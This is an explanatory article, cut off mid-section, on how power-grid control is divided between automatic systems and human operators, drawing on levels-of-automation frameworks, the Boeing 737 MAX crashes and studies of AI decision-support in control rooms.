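# Human oversight of automated control in power grids and other high-stakes industries, and whether operators accept it

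## How a power grid is controlled, and which decisions people still make

Human oversight of automated control means that a person can direct, approve or stop a machine that runs a physical process. Power grids, aircraft, ships and chemical plants have run largely on automatic control for decades, but people still watch the machinery and make some of the decisions. Industries differ in which decisions people keep and in how willing the people on shift are to hand over more of them. Control of a power grid ranges from devices that act within a tenth of a second without anyone's approval to decisions about the same lines that require a telephone call and take half an hour.

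### Balance, voltage and heat

A grid stores almost no energy in its wires, so power stations, batteries and other sources have to supply electricity at the instant customers use it. When they supply too little, the missing energy comes at first from the heavy spinning rotors of the large generators, which slow down. The rotors speed up when there is too much supply. They turn in step with the alternating current, so its frequency rises and falls with their speed, and operators use the frequency to judge whether the whole system is in balance. It should stay close to 50 hertz (cycles per second) in Europe and 60 in North America. A deep fall is dangerous because generators then disconnect to protect themselves, which makes the shortage worse.

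Voltage, loosely the electrical pressure at a point in the network, is more local. It depends on how heavily nearby lines are loaded and on reactive power, the part of the flow that sustains electric and magnetic fields without delivering energy. Voltage that is too high damages equipment, and voltage that drops too low can collapse across a region.

An overloaded power line carries so much current that it overheats, which makes an overhead line stretch and sag towards the ground. The higher the current, the sooner the equipment suffers damage, according to training slides from PJM, which coordinates the high-voltage grid in all or part of thirteen US states and Washington, D.C. A line therefore has several current limits, and the higher ones apply only for a short time. An operator cannot simply send less power down one line, because electricity divides itself among all the available paths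 according to their impedance (opposition to alternating current). To relieve a line, someone has to change the layout of the network or where power enters and leaves it.

Most of what operators do about overloads follows from the rule that the grid must keep working after losing any single element, such as a line, a transformer or a generator. The European Union's guideline on transmission system operation calls this the (N-1) criterion and requires the elements still in service after the failure to cope with the new situation without breaching any operating limit. Under the guideline, a grid is in the alert state when it is within all its limits but some listed failure would leave operators without a sufficient remedy. It enters the emergency state once it breaches a limit.

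The rule is expensive because it leaves capacity unused. Koster (2025) explains in *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, a master's thesis written at the Dutch grid company TenneT, that planners typically treat only half of the physical capacity as usable, so that the other half can take over after a failure. Operators sometimes load the network to 100 or 120 per cent of that secure level, knowingly accepting that certain failures during that time would cause an overload.

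### Who sits in the control room, and what they work with

A transmission system operator (TSO) is the company that runs the high-voltage grid of a country or region. Swissgrid, the Swiss TSO, has two control rooms, in Aarau and Prilly. *24/7 for a stable grid* (Ferraro, 2025) describes a shift there with a supervisor, a "helmsman" or "helmswoman" who switches lines and transformers, and a specialist who looks after frequency, voltage and the exchange of energy with neighbouring countries. Over an eight-week cycle, each person works seven early, seven midday and seven night shifts, is on call for seven more, and spends the rest of the time in the office. The night shifts add up to 378 hours a year.

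At TenneT, regular operators each manage a region of the grid, carry out switching and coordinate maintenance. Senior operators oversee the whole grid and take over difficult overloads. According to Koster, no outside degree prepares people for the job, so the company trains its own operators, many of whom used to work in substations.

Their main instrument is SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), a remote measurement and switching system. It collects voltages, flows and switch positions, and sends commands back out. Engineers at National Grid in Britain remotely control more than 300 substations and over 7,000 kilometres of overhead line from one such room. An energy management system, which runs on top of SCADA, estimates the state of the network from the measurements and then simulates the failure of one element after another, a process called contingency analysis. At PJM,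 this analysis covers the loss of every line and transformer in the bulk grid.

All of these systems send alarms, and operators receive too many. Marot, Kelly and colleagues (2022) report in *Perspectives on Future Power System Control Centers for Energy Transition* that each upgrade of protection and control equipment has tended to send more alarms and data points to the control room, until superfluous information overwhelms the operators. The information also arrives on many separate screens. They write that operators could manage up to about ten applications, but with more than that, they spend much of their effort working out which pieces of information belong together.

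Much of the planning happens before the shift begins. NESO's *What does a day in the ENCC look like?* describes three teams at Britain's national control centre. One forecasts demand from weeks ahead down to a day ahead, the second plans the network and the available generation from 24 hours to four hours ahead, and the third balances supply against demand minute by minute over the last four hours. In Britain, NESO does the balancing and National Grid does the switching, whereas most European TSOs do both.

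The distribution system operator (DSO) is the company that runs the medium- and low-voltage grid, which connects the TSO's grid to customers. The boundary between the two differs by country for historical reasons. TenneT runs the Dutch 110 and 150 kilovolt networks itself, from control rooms separate from those for the 220 and 380 kilovolt backbone. In other places a DSO runs the regional 110 kilovolt grid, as in *Training for Operating Staff in Control Centres as One Key Factor* (2026). Operators in a DSO's control room have traditionally spent their time finding faults, rerouting supply around them and sending out repair crews.

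### Which decisions fall on which time scale

How long a problem leaves for a response largely settles who responds to it.

| Typical time | Decision | Who or what decides | Fully automatic today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tens of milliseconds to about 0.1 second | Disconnect a short-circuited line or transformer | Protection relay in the substation | Yes |
| Under a second, once frequency falls past a set threshold | Cut off blocks of customers to stop the fall (automatic load shedding) | Relay | Yes |
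| Under a second to some seconds | Reconnect a line after a passing fault such as a lightning strike | Automatic recloser | Yes, on lines that have one |
| Seconds, complete by about 30 seconds | Halt a change in frequency | Controllers at power stations and batteries | Yes |
| 30 seconds to about 5 minutes | Bring frequency back to its normal value | Central controller of the TSO | Automatic, but operators watch and can take over |
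| Up to about 15 minutes | Call up further reserves | Operator | No |
| 5 minutes to an hour | Relieve an overloaded line by switching, by redispatch or, at the last, by ordering customers cut off | Operator | No |
| 4 to 24 hours ahead | Settle which lines and power stations will be available | Planners and operators | No, though software does the forecasts |
| Days to weeks ahead | Forecast demand, schedule maintenance | Planners | No, though software does much of the calculation |

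The speed of relays varies with voltage level and equipment. Reserves act in stages. Agora Energiewende's *Types of balancing reserves in response to real-time imbalances* shows them containing the frequency in the first 30 seconds and restoring it within 15 minutes, with the spent reserves replaced within an hour. European transmission system operators (TSOs) now buy some of these reserves on shared trading platforms. The *FAQ from Stakeholder Workshops* on two of these platforms gives delivery deadlines of 5 minutes for automatically activated reserves and 12.5 minutes for those a TSO requests.

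Operators once dispatched generation, forecast demand and reconnected every tripped line by hand. According to Marot and colleagues, automatic systems have since taken over the second-by-second control of generation, much of the reclosing, the security calculations and, increasingly, voltage control. Operators in most control rooms still do the switching, study the effects of planned outages and deal with failures that persist.

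Operators and automated systems share some decisions. A remedial action scheme is a device that detects one particular failure and immediately carries out a prepared response, such as disconnecting a generator, without human action. At PJM, an operator decides beforehand whether such a scheme should be on or off, directs its owner to change the setting, and logs the change.

### One overloaded line, from alarm to remedy

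Suppose two parallel lines, A and B, each carry 600 megavolt-amperes (MVA, the unit in which grid companies rate lines). Line B has a normal rating of 1,000 MVA, which it can carry indefinitely, an emergency rating of 1,150 and a "load dump" rating of 1,300. Neither line is overloaded, but the contingency analysis simulates the loss of line A, which shifts A's whole flow onto line B and raises B's load to 1,200 MVA. This simulated overload sets off an alarm in the control room.

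Under PJM's transmission operations manual (2026), operators have 30 minutes to deal with a simulated overload of this kind. They may use every effective measure except an order to cut off customers. They first need to confirm that the overload is real. A line's rating depends on the weather, so if the air around line B is cooler than the software assumes, the operator can agree on a more suitable rating with the line's owner and enter it by hand. If PJM and the owner disagree about what the line can carry, the lower figure applies until they agree.

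If the problem remains, the operator starts with remedies that cost nothing. It may be enough to adjust a phase angle regulator, a transformer that steers power from one path to another, or to open or close a switch in the network. The next step is redispatch, in which a power station on one side of the bottleneck produces less and one on the other side produces more. This costs money. Koster gives the same order for TenneT and adds that redispatch is slow, because operators have to contact the producers and wait for their answers. In one case he watched, they went back to monitoring other things while they waited.

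Now suppose line A fails before the remedy takes effect. A relay disconnects it in about a tenth of a second, and line B carries the predicted 1,200 MVA. The operator has 15 minutes to bring the flow below the emergency rating and may now cut off customers to do so. If the flow had exceeded the load dump rating of 1,300 MVA, the limit would have been 5 minutes. If PJM orders customers cut off, the owner of the lines must begin within 5 minutes of the order. PJM also wants the grid secure against the next failure within 30 minutes of the first.

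These allowances exist because metal takes time to heat up. PJM expects a line at its load dump rating to hold for at least 15 minutes without tripping. That gives a person time to compare remedies, which they would not have during a short circuit or a frequency collapse.

During Koster's visit to a TenneT control room, an overload appeared that was not in any forecast. The senior operator isolated part of the grid in a "pocket", which forced the power onto other routes. This fixed the overload quickly but left the grid with less redundancy. The operator then had to search through several systems, comparing forecasts with live measurements, to find out why the overload had occurred. Koster observed only eight operators over two half-shifts in a single room, which is too little to establish how often this happens. But the case shows that finding the cause of an overload can take more of an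 operator's attention than fixing it.

The condition of the grid also changes what an operator may demand of others. In the alert state, TenneT's operators ask producers to reduce output and can pay those who refuse. In an emergency, they issue instructions that producers must follow.

### Why the work is growing

A specialist in Swissgrid's control room told Ferraro (2025), in *Electricity never stops flowing*, that the company needed redispatch about once a year twenty years ago and now needs it several times a day. The specialist attributed the increase to solar and wind power, whose output changes with the weather. This is one employee's recollection in a company publication, so the exact ratio may be off, but the increase is consistent with what other grid companies describe.

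The weather is only part of the difficulty. G-PST Consortium's *Vision for the Control Room of the Future*, which the US research institute EPRI compiled with six grid companies, points out that generation and demand have changed quickly while the transmission network has hardly changed. The same lines have to carry more power, closer to their limits. Many of the new sources are small and sit on the DSO's network, where the TSO's operators cannot see them well. Rooftop panels are especially awkward because they hide part of the demand on a sunny day, and that demand reappears when a cloud passes. Forecasts are of limited help, because the ones Koster saw in use ran only every one to three hours and gave no reason for the problems they predicted.

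Building more lines, the obvious answer, makes operators' work harder in the short run. To connect a new wind farm or replace an old line, a grid company has to take existing equipment out of service. Each outage temporarily weakens the grid and brings more crews, phone calls and chances of a mistake. Marot and colleagues count the growing communication between TSOs, DSOs and markets as a further load on the same few people.

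Smart-grid devices, meaning sensors and automatic controls spread through the network, relieve some of this pressure but give the control room more to supervise. Dynamic line rating, for example, uses sensors near a line to measure local conditions and continually recalculate how much the line can carry, which often frees capacity. PJM's software checks each new set of ratings and puts it into use automatically, but an operator can switch to a manual mode in which a person must approve each new set. When the rating system fails, the line's owner has 5 minutes to alert the operator and provide a substitute figure. The operator must then agree to the figure, enter it if necessary, and log it.

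The other pressure is the speed at which grid conditions can change. Solar panels, batteries and most modern wind turbines connect through power electronics and have no heavy rotor turning in step with the grid. With fewer such rotors in service, frequency moves faster after a failure. In *The Future Role of Human Operators in Highly Automated Electric Power Systems*, Prostejovsky, Brosinsky and colleagues (2019) attribute the interest in automatic grid management to these faster and more complex dynamics, and even ask whether safe operation will need human guidance at all. Marot and colleagues note that problems on the old grid usually developed slowly and in familiar ways, so operators had ready-made responses. They expect newer kinds of problems to arrive faster and with less warning, and think it will stop being feasible to rely mainly on operators' knowledge and awareness of the moment.

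That forecast comes from engineers at grid companies and research institutes who are designing the replacement, and it rests more on professional experience than on measured workload. In *Requirements for Future Control Room and Visualization Features in the Web-of-Cells Framework*, Tornelli, Zuelli and colleagues (2017) surveyed network operators, most of them European DSOs, who gave a more moderate answer. The operators expected automation to take over or support fault location, recovery and network reconfiguration. The recommendation was still to keep a person on duty around the clock, because automatic systems cannot handle every failure.

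Nearly all of these proposals change the operator's job. The G-PST Consortium wants operators trained to supervise automatic systems, study the risks of the coming hours, and step in when the automation goes wrong. Marot and colleagues would generally still have an operator confirm nontrivial decisions, partly because this helps the operator stay aware of the grid's state. They would consider dropping the confirmation where the response has to be fast and the automatic process has consistently produced the expected result.

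## What it means for a person to be in the loop

Grid engineers, lawyers and software companies all talk about keeping a person "in the loop", but they do not all mean the same thing by it. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) distinguishes setups ranging from trivial monitoring, through a single human action at the end, to involved interaction between person and machine. On this account, whether human oversight makes a system safer depends on which setup the designer builds.

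The loop is the cycle of measuring a process, deciding what to do, acting, and measuring again. A person is in the loop when the automatic system cannot act until that person decides. A person is on the loop when the system acts by itself while the person watches and can stop it. A system is fully automatic when it decides and acts, and no person can intervene before the action takes effect.

One way to tell these arrangements apart is to ask what happens when the operator leaves the room. If the operator is in the loop, the system does not act until they return. If they are on the loop, the system acts without them, although they could have stopped it had they been at the desk. A fully automatic system acts the same way whether or not an operator is present.

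### One decision at a time

Each term describes a single decision. When a power line fails and its neighbour overloads, a relay disconnects the failed line fully automatically. The operator then decides which power stations should change their output, and is in the loop because the stations wait for the instruction. Meanwhile, a central controller keeps correcting the frequency, with the operator on the loop. These all happen in one control room within a quarter of an hour, so saying that the grid as a whole has a person in the loop means little.

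Even one device can involve more than one arrangement. A PJM operator is in the loop when deciding whether to switch on a remedial action scheme, but once the failure occurs, the scheme carries out its prepared response fully automatically. Similarly, the frequency controller sends new instructions every few seconds, too fast for anyone to veto a particular one, so the operator supervises it by judging whether it should keep running.

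*Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) points out that almost any machine counts as fully autonomous if its task is small enough. Its example is the DARPA Urban Challenge, a US competition for driverless vehicles, where some of the unsuccessful entries could follow a road but could not deal with traffic. The same vehicles were therefore fully autonomous at following an empty road and semi-autonomous at driving through a town. A claim about human control is incomplete unless it specifies which decision it refers to.

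### Ten levels of automation

The best-known scale of automation comes from work on underwater robots. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people remotely operate undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms. They did not think a fully autonomous robot was feasible with the technology of the time, so they described intermediate ways to divide a decision between a person and a computer. The table gives the ten levels in their usual shortened form and adds the corresponding loop term.

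| Level | What the computer does | Position of the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Decides and acts alone |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | In the loop |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | In the loop |
| 4 | Suggests one option | In the loop |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | In the loop |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts | On the loop |
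| 7 | Acts, then always reports | Outside the loop (fully automatic) |
| 8 | Acts, then reports if asked | Outside the loop |
| 9 | Acts, then reports if it decides to | Outside the loop |
| 10 | Acts and ignores the person | Outside the loop |

The biggest change comes between levels 5 and 6, where the computer no longer needs the operator's approval and acts unless the operator objects. Levels 2 to 4 differ only in how many options the operator sees, and levels 7 to 9 only in what the operator learns afterwards. Above level 6, the levels don't match the loop terms exactly, because some actions are slow enough for the operator to intervene after they start. If a computer orders a power station to reduce its output over ten minutes and then reports the order, the operator can still cancel most of the reduction, and so is on the loop at level 7.

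The usual, shortened table leaves out two details of the three-page original. According to Johnson and colleagues, the original's title restricted the levels to "a single elemental decisive step", the same restriction that applies to the loop terms. At level 6 of the original, the computer informs the person "in plenty of time to stop it". The shortened table gives the person only a restricted time, which could be too short to be useful.

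### Four stages of a decision

A single number also doesn't show which parts of the task are automated. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore divides a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. Four functions from the grid show how widely these degrees can vary.

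| Function | Gathering | Analysing | Choosing | Acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relay disconnects a short-circuited line | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic, level 7 (the control room gets an alarm) | Automatic |
| Central controller restores frequency | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic, but an operator can take over | Automatic |
| Operator redispatches power stations to relieve a line | Automatic | Mostly automatic; the operator checks that the overload is real | Operator, level 1 | Operator instructs, power stations carry out |
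| GridOptions proposes ways to prevent an overload | Automatic | Automatic | Tool offers several plans and the operator picks, level 3 | Operator |

GridOptions is one of the first AI-based decision-support tools in a TSO's control room. It searches for plans that would prevent overloads within the next 24 hours, weighing the protection each plan gives the grid against the complexity of carrying it out. Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025) report in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* that operators previously devised remedies and carried them out themselves. The tool changes the choosing stage but not the acting stage, so in the table it differs from ordinary redispatch mainly in one cell.

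The same framework, whose contributors include staff of the Dutch and French TSOs, classes GridOptions as "AI-assisted full human control". It also describes two other modes. In joint decision-making, the person and the AI can each observe, decide and act, and must keep each other informed of who is doing what. In "full AI-based control", the operator still chooses which automatic building blocks make up a task, but ideally never intervenes inside one. Leyli-abadi and colleagues also require a way back to finer human control when something fails.

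### When control is only formal

The loop terms and the levels describe who may decide. An operator has formal control of a decision when the rules and the software allow that person to approve, refuse or stop it. Control is effective when the operator could also recognise a wrong action and bring about a better one in time. A lower level does not always give the operator more effective control. An operator with ten minutes to stop a well-explained action (level 6) may have more effective control than one who has to approve a stream of unexplained requests (level 5).

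The gap between the two kinds of control is old. The US National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) observed that automation was creating jobs with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) describe a related mistake by lawmakers, which they call the MABA-MABA trap, after lists of what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at". Lawmakers add a person to make up for an algorithm's weaknesses, as if the strengths of the two would add up. Crootof and colleagues argue that a person and a machine working together have problems that neither has alone, so the law should regulate the combined system.

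Effective control seems to need five things: information, time, competence, authority and a real alternative. They come from separate accounts.

Johnson and colleagues give the fullest account of the information a person needs from a computer to approve its action, including the reasoning behind the action and how confident the computer is in it. The person also needs time, which Sheridan and Verplank's original level 6 describes as "plenty of time." How much time that is depends on what the operator has to check.

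Leyli-abadi and colleagues say that a competent operator should know the grid, what the AI can and cannot do, their own strengths and weaknesses, and how their decisions affect other people's. The ten levels cover the condition of authority because they specify who makes the final decision. Authority is the easiest of the five conditions to write into a procedure, but a company that does only this gives its operators only formal control.

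The need for a real alternative comes from Johnson and colleagues' argument about filtering. A computer that collects options ranks lower on the scale than one that selects an action, but it may hold more of the power if it can leave out options that the person has no other way of finding. An operator who can only accept or reject one proposal is in a similar position when rejecting it leaves the overload in place. GridOptions reduces this problem by presenting several plans with the evidence for and against each, although operators still see only the plans that its search produced.

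These accounts are arguments about design and do not show that the five conditions are sufficient. An operator could meet all five and still not be paying attention. The accounts are more useful for finding out what went wrong when a person had the final say and it made no difference.

### A veto, a batch and a relay

Suppose a control system announces a switching action and carries it out unless the operator objects within ten seconds. The operator is on the loop, at level 6 in its shortened form. Ten seconds is long enough to stop an action the operator already knows is wrong, for instance because a repair crew is working on the line, but too short to compare the action with other remedies. If the operator is on the telephone, the system is fully automatic for that decision. When the log records "no objection", someone reading it later cannot tell whether the operator agreed or never saw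 the message.

If the grid can safely wait, a longer deadline would help, and so would a rule that the system does nothing unless the operator answers. If the grid cannot wait, the company should call the action automatic and test it to the standard for automatic actions.

Suppose an operator approves 200 switching steps with one click. The operator is in the loop for the plan. For each individual step, the operator is on the loop if the system allows enough time to interrupt it, and otherwise the step is fully automatic. An experimental remote-controlled arm at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology worked similarly in the late 1970s. The user assembled a sequence of commands, such as those for unscrewing a nut, and started it with one button. The user could halt the sequence at any point with a stop button, or take immediate manual control by pulling on the control stick.

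Whether the approval is effective depends on more than the number of steps. If the 200 steps form a familiar procedure for taking a substation out of service, an experienced operator can judge it as a whole. If software has generated a new sequence, somebody has to read it, and at ten seconds a step this takes 33 minutes, longer than the half-hour PJM allows for dealing with a simulated overload. The grid may also change between the approval and step 150. Asking for a new approval at each point where a mistake would become hard to undo would restore much of the operator's control without requiring 200 clicks.

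An engineer chose last year how much current should make the relay disconnect the line, and tonight the relay disconnects it. The disconnection is fully automatic, because nobody decided that this line should open now. The engineer was in the loop only for the choice of setting, and probably had better information and more time for that choice than anyone in the control room has tonight. But the setting had to cover a whole class of faults, and the engineer chose it without knowing which lines would be out for maintenance this evening.

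Choosing a setting does not put a person in the loop for everything that follows. If it did, no machine would be fully automatic, because somebody configured every one. The engineer's work is still a form of human control, and for short circuits it is the only practical one. It depends on someone reviewing the settings when the network changes, whereas control room operators can take account of the network as it is. PJM's remedial action schemes fall between the two, because an operator can check the day's conditions before switching one on.

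### The Boeing 737 MAX

The two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX show what can happen when people have the formal power to stop a machine but the other conditions are not met. The aircraft's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward, and they tended to push the nose up in some steep manoeuvres. To counter this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which tilted the horizontal tail to bring the nose down. The original version relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the sensor wrongly reported a dangerously steep angle, MCAS pushed the nose down in level flight.

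By the definitions above, pilots were on the loop, and they had two ways to intervene. Switches on the control wheel moved the tail back and interrupted MCAS, but MCAS started again five seconds after the pilot released them if the sensor still showed a steep angle. A pair of cutout switches disconnected the electric motor that moved the tail, and pilots then had to adjust the tail with a hand-turned wheel.

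In October 2018, the captain of Lion Air Flight 610 countered MCAS more than twenty times before the aircraft crashed into the sea off Indonesia with 189 people on board. Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manuals, so the crew did not know what system they were countering. The day before, another crew, with a third pilot in the cockpit, had met the same fault in the same aircraft, used the cutout switches and landed safely. The switches could stop MCAS, but the crew of Flight 610 had no explanation of the fault and little time to find one, because the aircraft crashed about eleven minutes after take-off.

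Boeing and the US aviation regulator then reminded pilots of the cutout switches. In March 2019, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 used them. By then the aircraft was flying very fast, with its engines still at take-off thrust, and the force of the air on the tail made the wheel too hard to turn by hand. The crew switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board. Flight 302's pilots had the information that the Lion Air crew lacked, but turning the automation off left them with a manual control that they could not move.

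Other errors contributed to both accidents, including faulty maintenance in the Lion Air case, and a quicker or better-trained crew might have recovered. But a safety case that relies on people to stop a machine must be based on how ordinary crews perform under pressure. The equivalent test for a grid is whether operators can switch off the automation and run the network by hand in its worst likely condition.

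### Do levels misdescribe joint work?

Johnson and colleagues reject levels as a basis for design. They argue that people and machines working together depend on each other in ways that a scale of independence leaves out. The scale ranks gathering options, selecting one and reporting the result, although these are different kinds of activity with no natural order of importance. It also implies that one party finishes before the other begins, whereas in most teamwork both are active at once. At level 6, for example, a person who has time to stop the computer must be watching and judging it as it works, yet the original list of functions doesn't include "stop".

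Their broader complaint is about substitution, the idea that a machine can take over one part of a job without changing the rest. Contingency analysis, which simulates one failure after another, supports their complaint. The computer does all of the calculation, yet operators gain control because they can act before an overload occurs. A simple scale from human to machine would instead imply that more automation means less human control.

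In their defence, Sheridan and Verplank never claimed so much for their levels. Johnson and colleagues themselves attribute part of the problem to later researchers, who took levels meant for a single step and applied them to whole systems. Sheridan later remarked that people had taken the descriptions more seriously than expected. Parasuraman and colleagues did not assume that automation simply replaces human activity, since they wrote that it changes that activity too. Their four stages at least partly answer the complaint about mixing different activities. Johnson and colleagues object that the stages still leave out how the two parties depend on each other, and that objection stands.

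People who work with such scales have continued the dispute. EE World's *researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* describes a journal issue on the subject that opened with a critique by the engineer David Kaber.

Operators, investigators and regulators have to be able to say whether, for a given decision, the machine could act without a person's consent and whether anyone could have stopped it. Levels of automation remain useful for answering that narrow question, but they are a poor guide to designing the work around the decision. Johnson and colleagues would instead list what the person and the computer need from each other for each activity.

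Operators using GridOptions need to see its plans and their drawbacks. They may also know things that are missing from the tool's data, but the first version gives them no good way to enter this information. Leyli-abadi and colleagues propose letting operators enter their own remedy and compare it with the tool's. This would keep the level of automation about the same while giving operators an alternative that the software had not chosen for them.

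## Why some industries refuse fully automatic decisions

In *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators*, Marot, Rozier and colleagues (2020), engineers at the French transmission system operator RTE, reject the idea of a grid that runs itself. They think that today only people can reasonably provide the coordination, responsibility, accountability and explainability that running a grid requires. They can see why a grid company might want full automation, since operation keeps getting more complex and operators can absorb only so much.

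Together with reasons from other industries, this makes an argument with five premises:

1. Rare situations fall outside what the designers planned for or what the system learned from.
2. Errors spread, and nobody can undo them.
3. Some decisions weigh one person's interests against another's.
4. Someone has to answer for the outcome.
5. Nobody can verify or secure the system well enough.

Better engineering could weaken the premises about rare situations, spreading errors and verification, but the need for someone to be accountable would remain even if the machine never made a mistake. None of the five premises alone shows that a person must approve every action. Having a person on the loop may be enough, and sometimes a mechanical limit on what the system can do is enough.

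### What machines now do better

Refusing full automation is harder to defend because people are not plainly better than machines at the work. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts and his colleagues, studying air traffic control, listed what people and machines each did better. People were better at detecting faint sights and sounds, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts after a long time, reasoning from particular cases to general rules, and exercising judgement. Machines were better at responding quickly, applying force smoothly, repeating routine tasks, storing information briefly, calculating, and doing many things at once. The MABA-MABA trap ("men are better at, machines are better at") is named after lists like this one.

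Supporters of full automation now dispute every ability listed as a human strength. Laser and infrared sensors detect things people cannot see. In 2015, image-recognition networks began to make fewer errors than people on a standard set of photographs. AlphaZero, a program that learned by playing against itself, became stronger than any human at chess, shogi and Go, which supporters take as a sign of flexibility. For judgement, they cite a model that predicted which women would develop breast cancer within five years better than the usual risk calculator. For reasoning, they cite software that predicts protein structures and language models that pass the American bar exam.

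The 1951 list is therefore out of date as an account of abilities. But these successes are weaker evidence about control rooms, because each came in a task with an agreed measure of success and either plenty of examples or a perfect simulator. An operator facing an unfamiliar failure may have few examples and no such simulator, and may first have to decide which of several goals matters most.

Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey (2014) pooled earlier experiments on people working with automated systems and found that routine performance improved as the degree of automation rose, although people coped worse when heavily automated systems failed. If a machine is already more reliable than its operator, overriding it will mostly add delay and mistakes.

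A grid company that refuses automation may give up a lot or very little, depending on the task. RAND, a US research organisation, modelled a bitterly cold week in Europe. In its model, software that adjusted heating and cooling in commercial and industrial buildings more than doubled energy reserves and cut average costs by around 10 per cent. Software that moved electricity use to cheaper hours improved reserves but had little effect on prices, and automatic control of wind turbines saved almost nothing.

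### Rare situations

A protection relay handles the types of faults its engineers planned for, and a learning system handles situations similar to its training examples. RAND warns that an AI could act erratically in a natural disaster or another emergency that its training data barely cover. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (2021) describes experienced operators using expert knowledge that existing machine-learning models cannot easily capture. An operator may remember, for example, that a certain switch sticks in cold weather, even though no data set contains that fact.

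But an event that is rare for the machine is usually rare for the operator too. The same paper cites the Texas blackouts of early 2021, in which operators struggled badly with an event outside their normal experience. Marot and Rozier's group at RTE explain why expertise may not help. Experts decide quickly by recognising familiar patterns, which can make them overconfident and inclined to overlook the one unusual reading. Newcomers reason more deliberately but may be too slow. Learning a different part of the grid can take an operator months, whereas a computer can train on thousands of simulated failures before it goes into use.

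The best argument for keeping an operator involved is that a person doesn't need to be better than the machine at rare events, as long as the two fail in different ways. Software trained in a simulator has no training in conditions the simulator leaves out. An operator who notices that the readings make no sense can phone a substation and ask someone to look.

The RTE engineers also argued that AI had quick, intuitive intelligence but lacked the slower, reasoning kind, so operators should supply the reasoning. That judgement about the AI of 2020 is now dated, because newer systems do work through problems step by step. The case for keeping an operator now depends more on having separate sources of information than on any mental ability machines lack.

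Whether human judgment helps also depends on how much time there is. A telephone call can help with an overload, but a frequency collapse happens too fast for one, however unusual the cause. The argument supports keeping people in charge of rare problems that develop slowly, but rare problems that develop quickly still need an automatic response, even though it has gaps.

### Errors that spread

On a grid, an overload can spread from one line to the next. Customers cannot get back the hours they spend without power, and a damaged transformer can take months to replace. Operators' mistakes can spread in the same way, but automation adds the possibility that similar software at many companies will react to one another's actions faster than anyone can follow.

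Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025) simulated a version of this problem in *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, a RAND working paper that has not been formally peer reviewed. Some players are companies that run power stations, and the others are "load aggregators", which take on electricity demand on behalf of groups of customers. None is a grid company.

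Each power station tries to keep its costs down, and each aggregator gains from the electricity its customers use. All of them suffer a heavy penalty when supply and demand differ. The score for the whole system is the aggregators' benefits minus the power stations' costs and the penalty. At each step, the program picks one player at random. Unless a communication failure has cut that player off, it chooses a new level of output or consumption. The probability that it chooses action *a* is

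Pr(*a*) = exp(*T* · *u*(*a*)) / Σ exp(*T* · *u*(*a′*)),

where *u*(*a*) is the player's own payoff if everyone else stays put, and the sum covers every action the player can consider. A high *T* means that the player nearly always picks the best action, and a low *T* makes the choice more random. Players therefore usually choose well but sometimes choose badly.

The simulations gave AI users one advantage at a time. They could consider every possible action while other players considered only small changes, or they had more turns, fewer communication failures, or a higher *T*. Tapia and colleagues mainly compared cases with 1, 3, 6, 10 and 12 AI users of each kind, and ran each case 50 times for 1,000 steps.

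Only the wider choice of actions caused a decline. With few AI users, the system's score climbed to about −15,000, close to the best possible value of around zero. As their number grew, more runs dropped towards a stable level of about −4.5 million. The paper describes its most favourable case as three AI users of each kind in one passage and six in another, so it is unclear where the decline starts. When the AI users were also restricted to small changes, the score settled at about −970,000. This prevented the collapse, but the score was much worse than with a few unrestricted AI users.

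The decline happens because a player with a full range of actions occasionally makes a large, bad move. The next player may be unable to compensate, since a power station has a limited ability to correct an aggregator's mistake. Restricting a player to small changes limits the size of its mistakes.

RAND writes in its account for general readers that companies without AI struggled to make sense of the AI users' unexpected moves. But the model does not represent players' understanding, and those without AI differ only in having fewer actions to choose from. The result is therefore evidence for limiting how far an automatic system can move in one step, and it provides very little evidence about human judgement. Tapia and colleagues recommend human oversight, but they also suggest regulating the range of actions or keeping AI away from critical positions.

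The model should also be treated with caution because it contains no overloaded lines or cascading failures, and because Tapia and colleagues could not fully reproduce the earlier model on which they built it. Their model also has no central body that can make several players act together. They say such a body might allow recovery, and a real grid has one, the transmission system operator (TSO).

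Limits can contain an automatic system's errors, but they don't remove the need for an operator. Engineers have to set a limit, like a relay's setting, before they know the conditions in which it will apply. The simulations suggest that a tight limit wastes much of the benefit of automatic control. One compromise is to let the system make small changes by itself and require an operator's approval for large ones.

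### Choosing whom to disconnect

When a grid runs short of power, some customers have to go without. RAND gives the example of an AI that diverts electricity away from older, less efficient homes because this improves the grid's performance. The people in those homes may be the ones who would suffer most from losing their heating. An efficiency target would not account for this unless someone had included it.

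But load-shedding relays already disconnect customers, and no grid company proposes to replace them with an operator. It is also doubtful that an operator makes fairer choices during an emergency than a rule does. The operator sees substations and megawatts and may not know who lives in the areas that would lose power. A written rule at least treats similar districts alike, and outsiders can inspect it beforehand.

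The relay, however, follows a plan made by people, who decided which districts to cut first and which hospitals to spare, and had time to consult others. So this premise requires people to do the weighing, but they may do it months in advance. It is a strong objection to software that sets its own priorities during a shortage, but little objection to software that carries out an agreed plan.

Plans still omit things, such as a temporary clinic on a circuit listed as ordinary housing. Someone needs the authority to depart from the plan when there is time.

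### Someone has to answer

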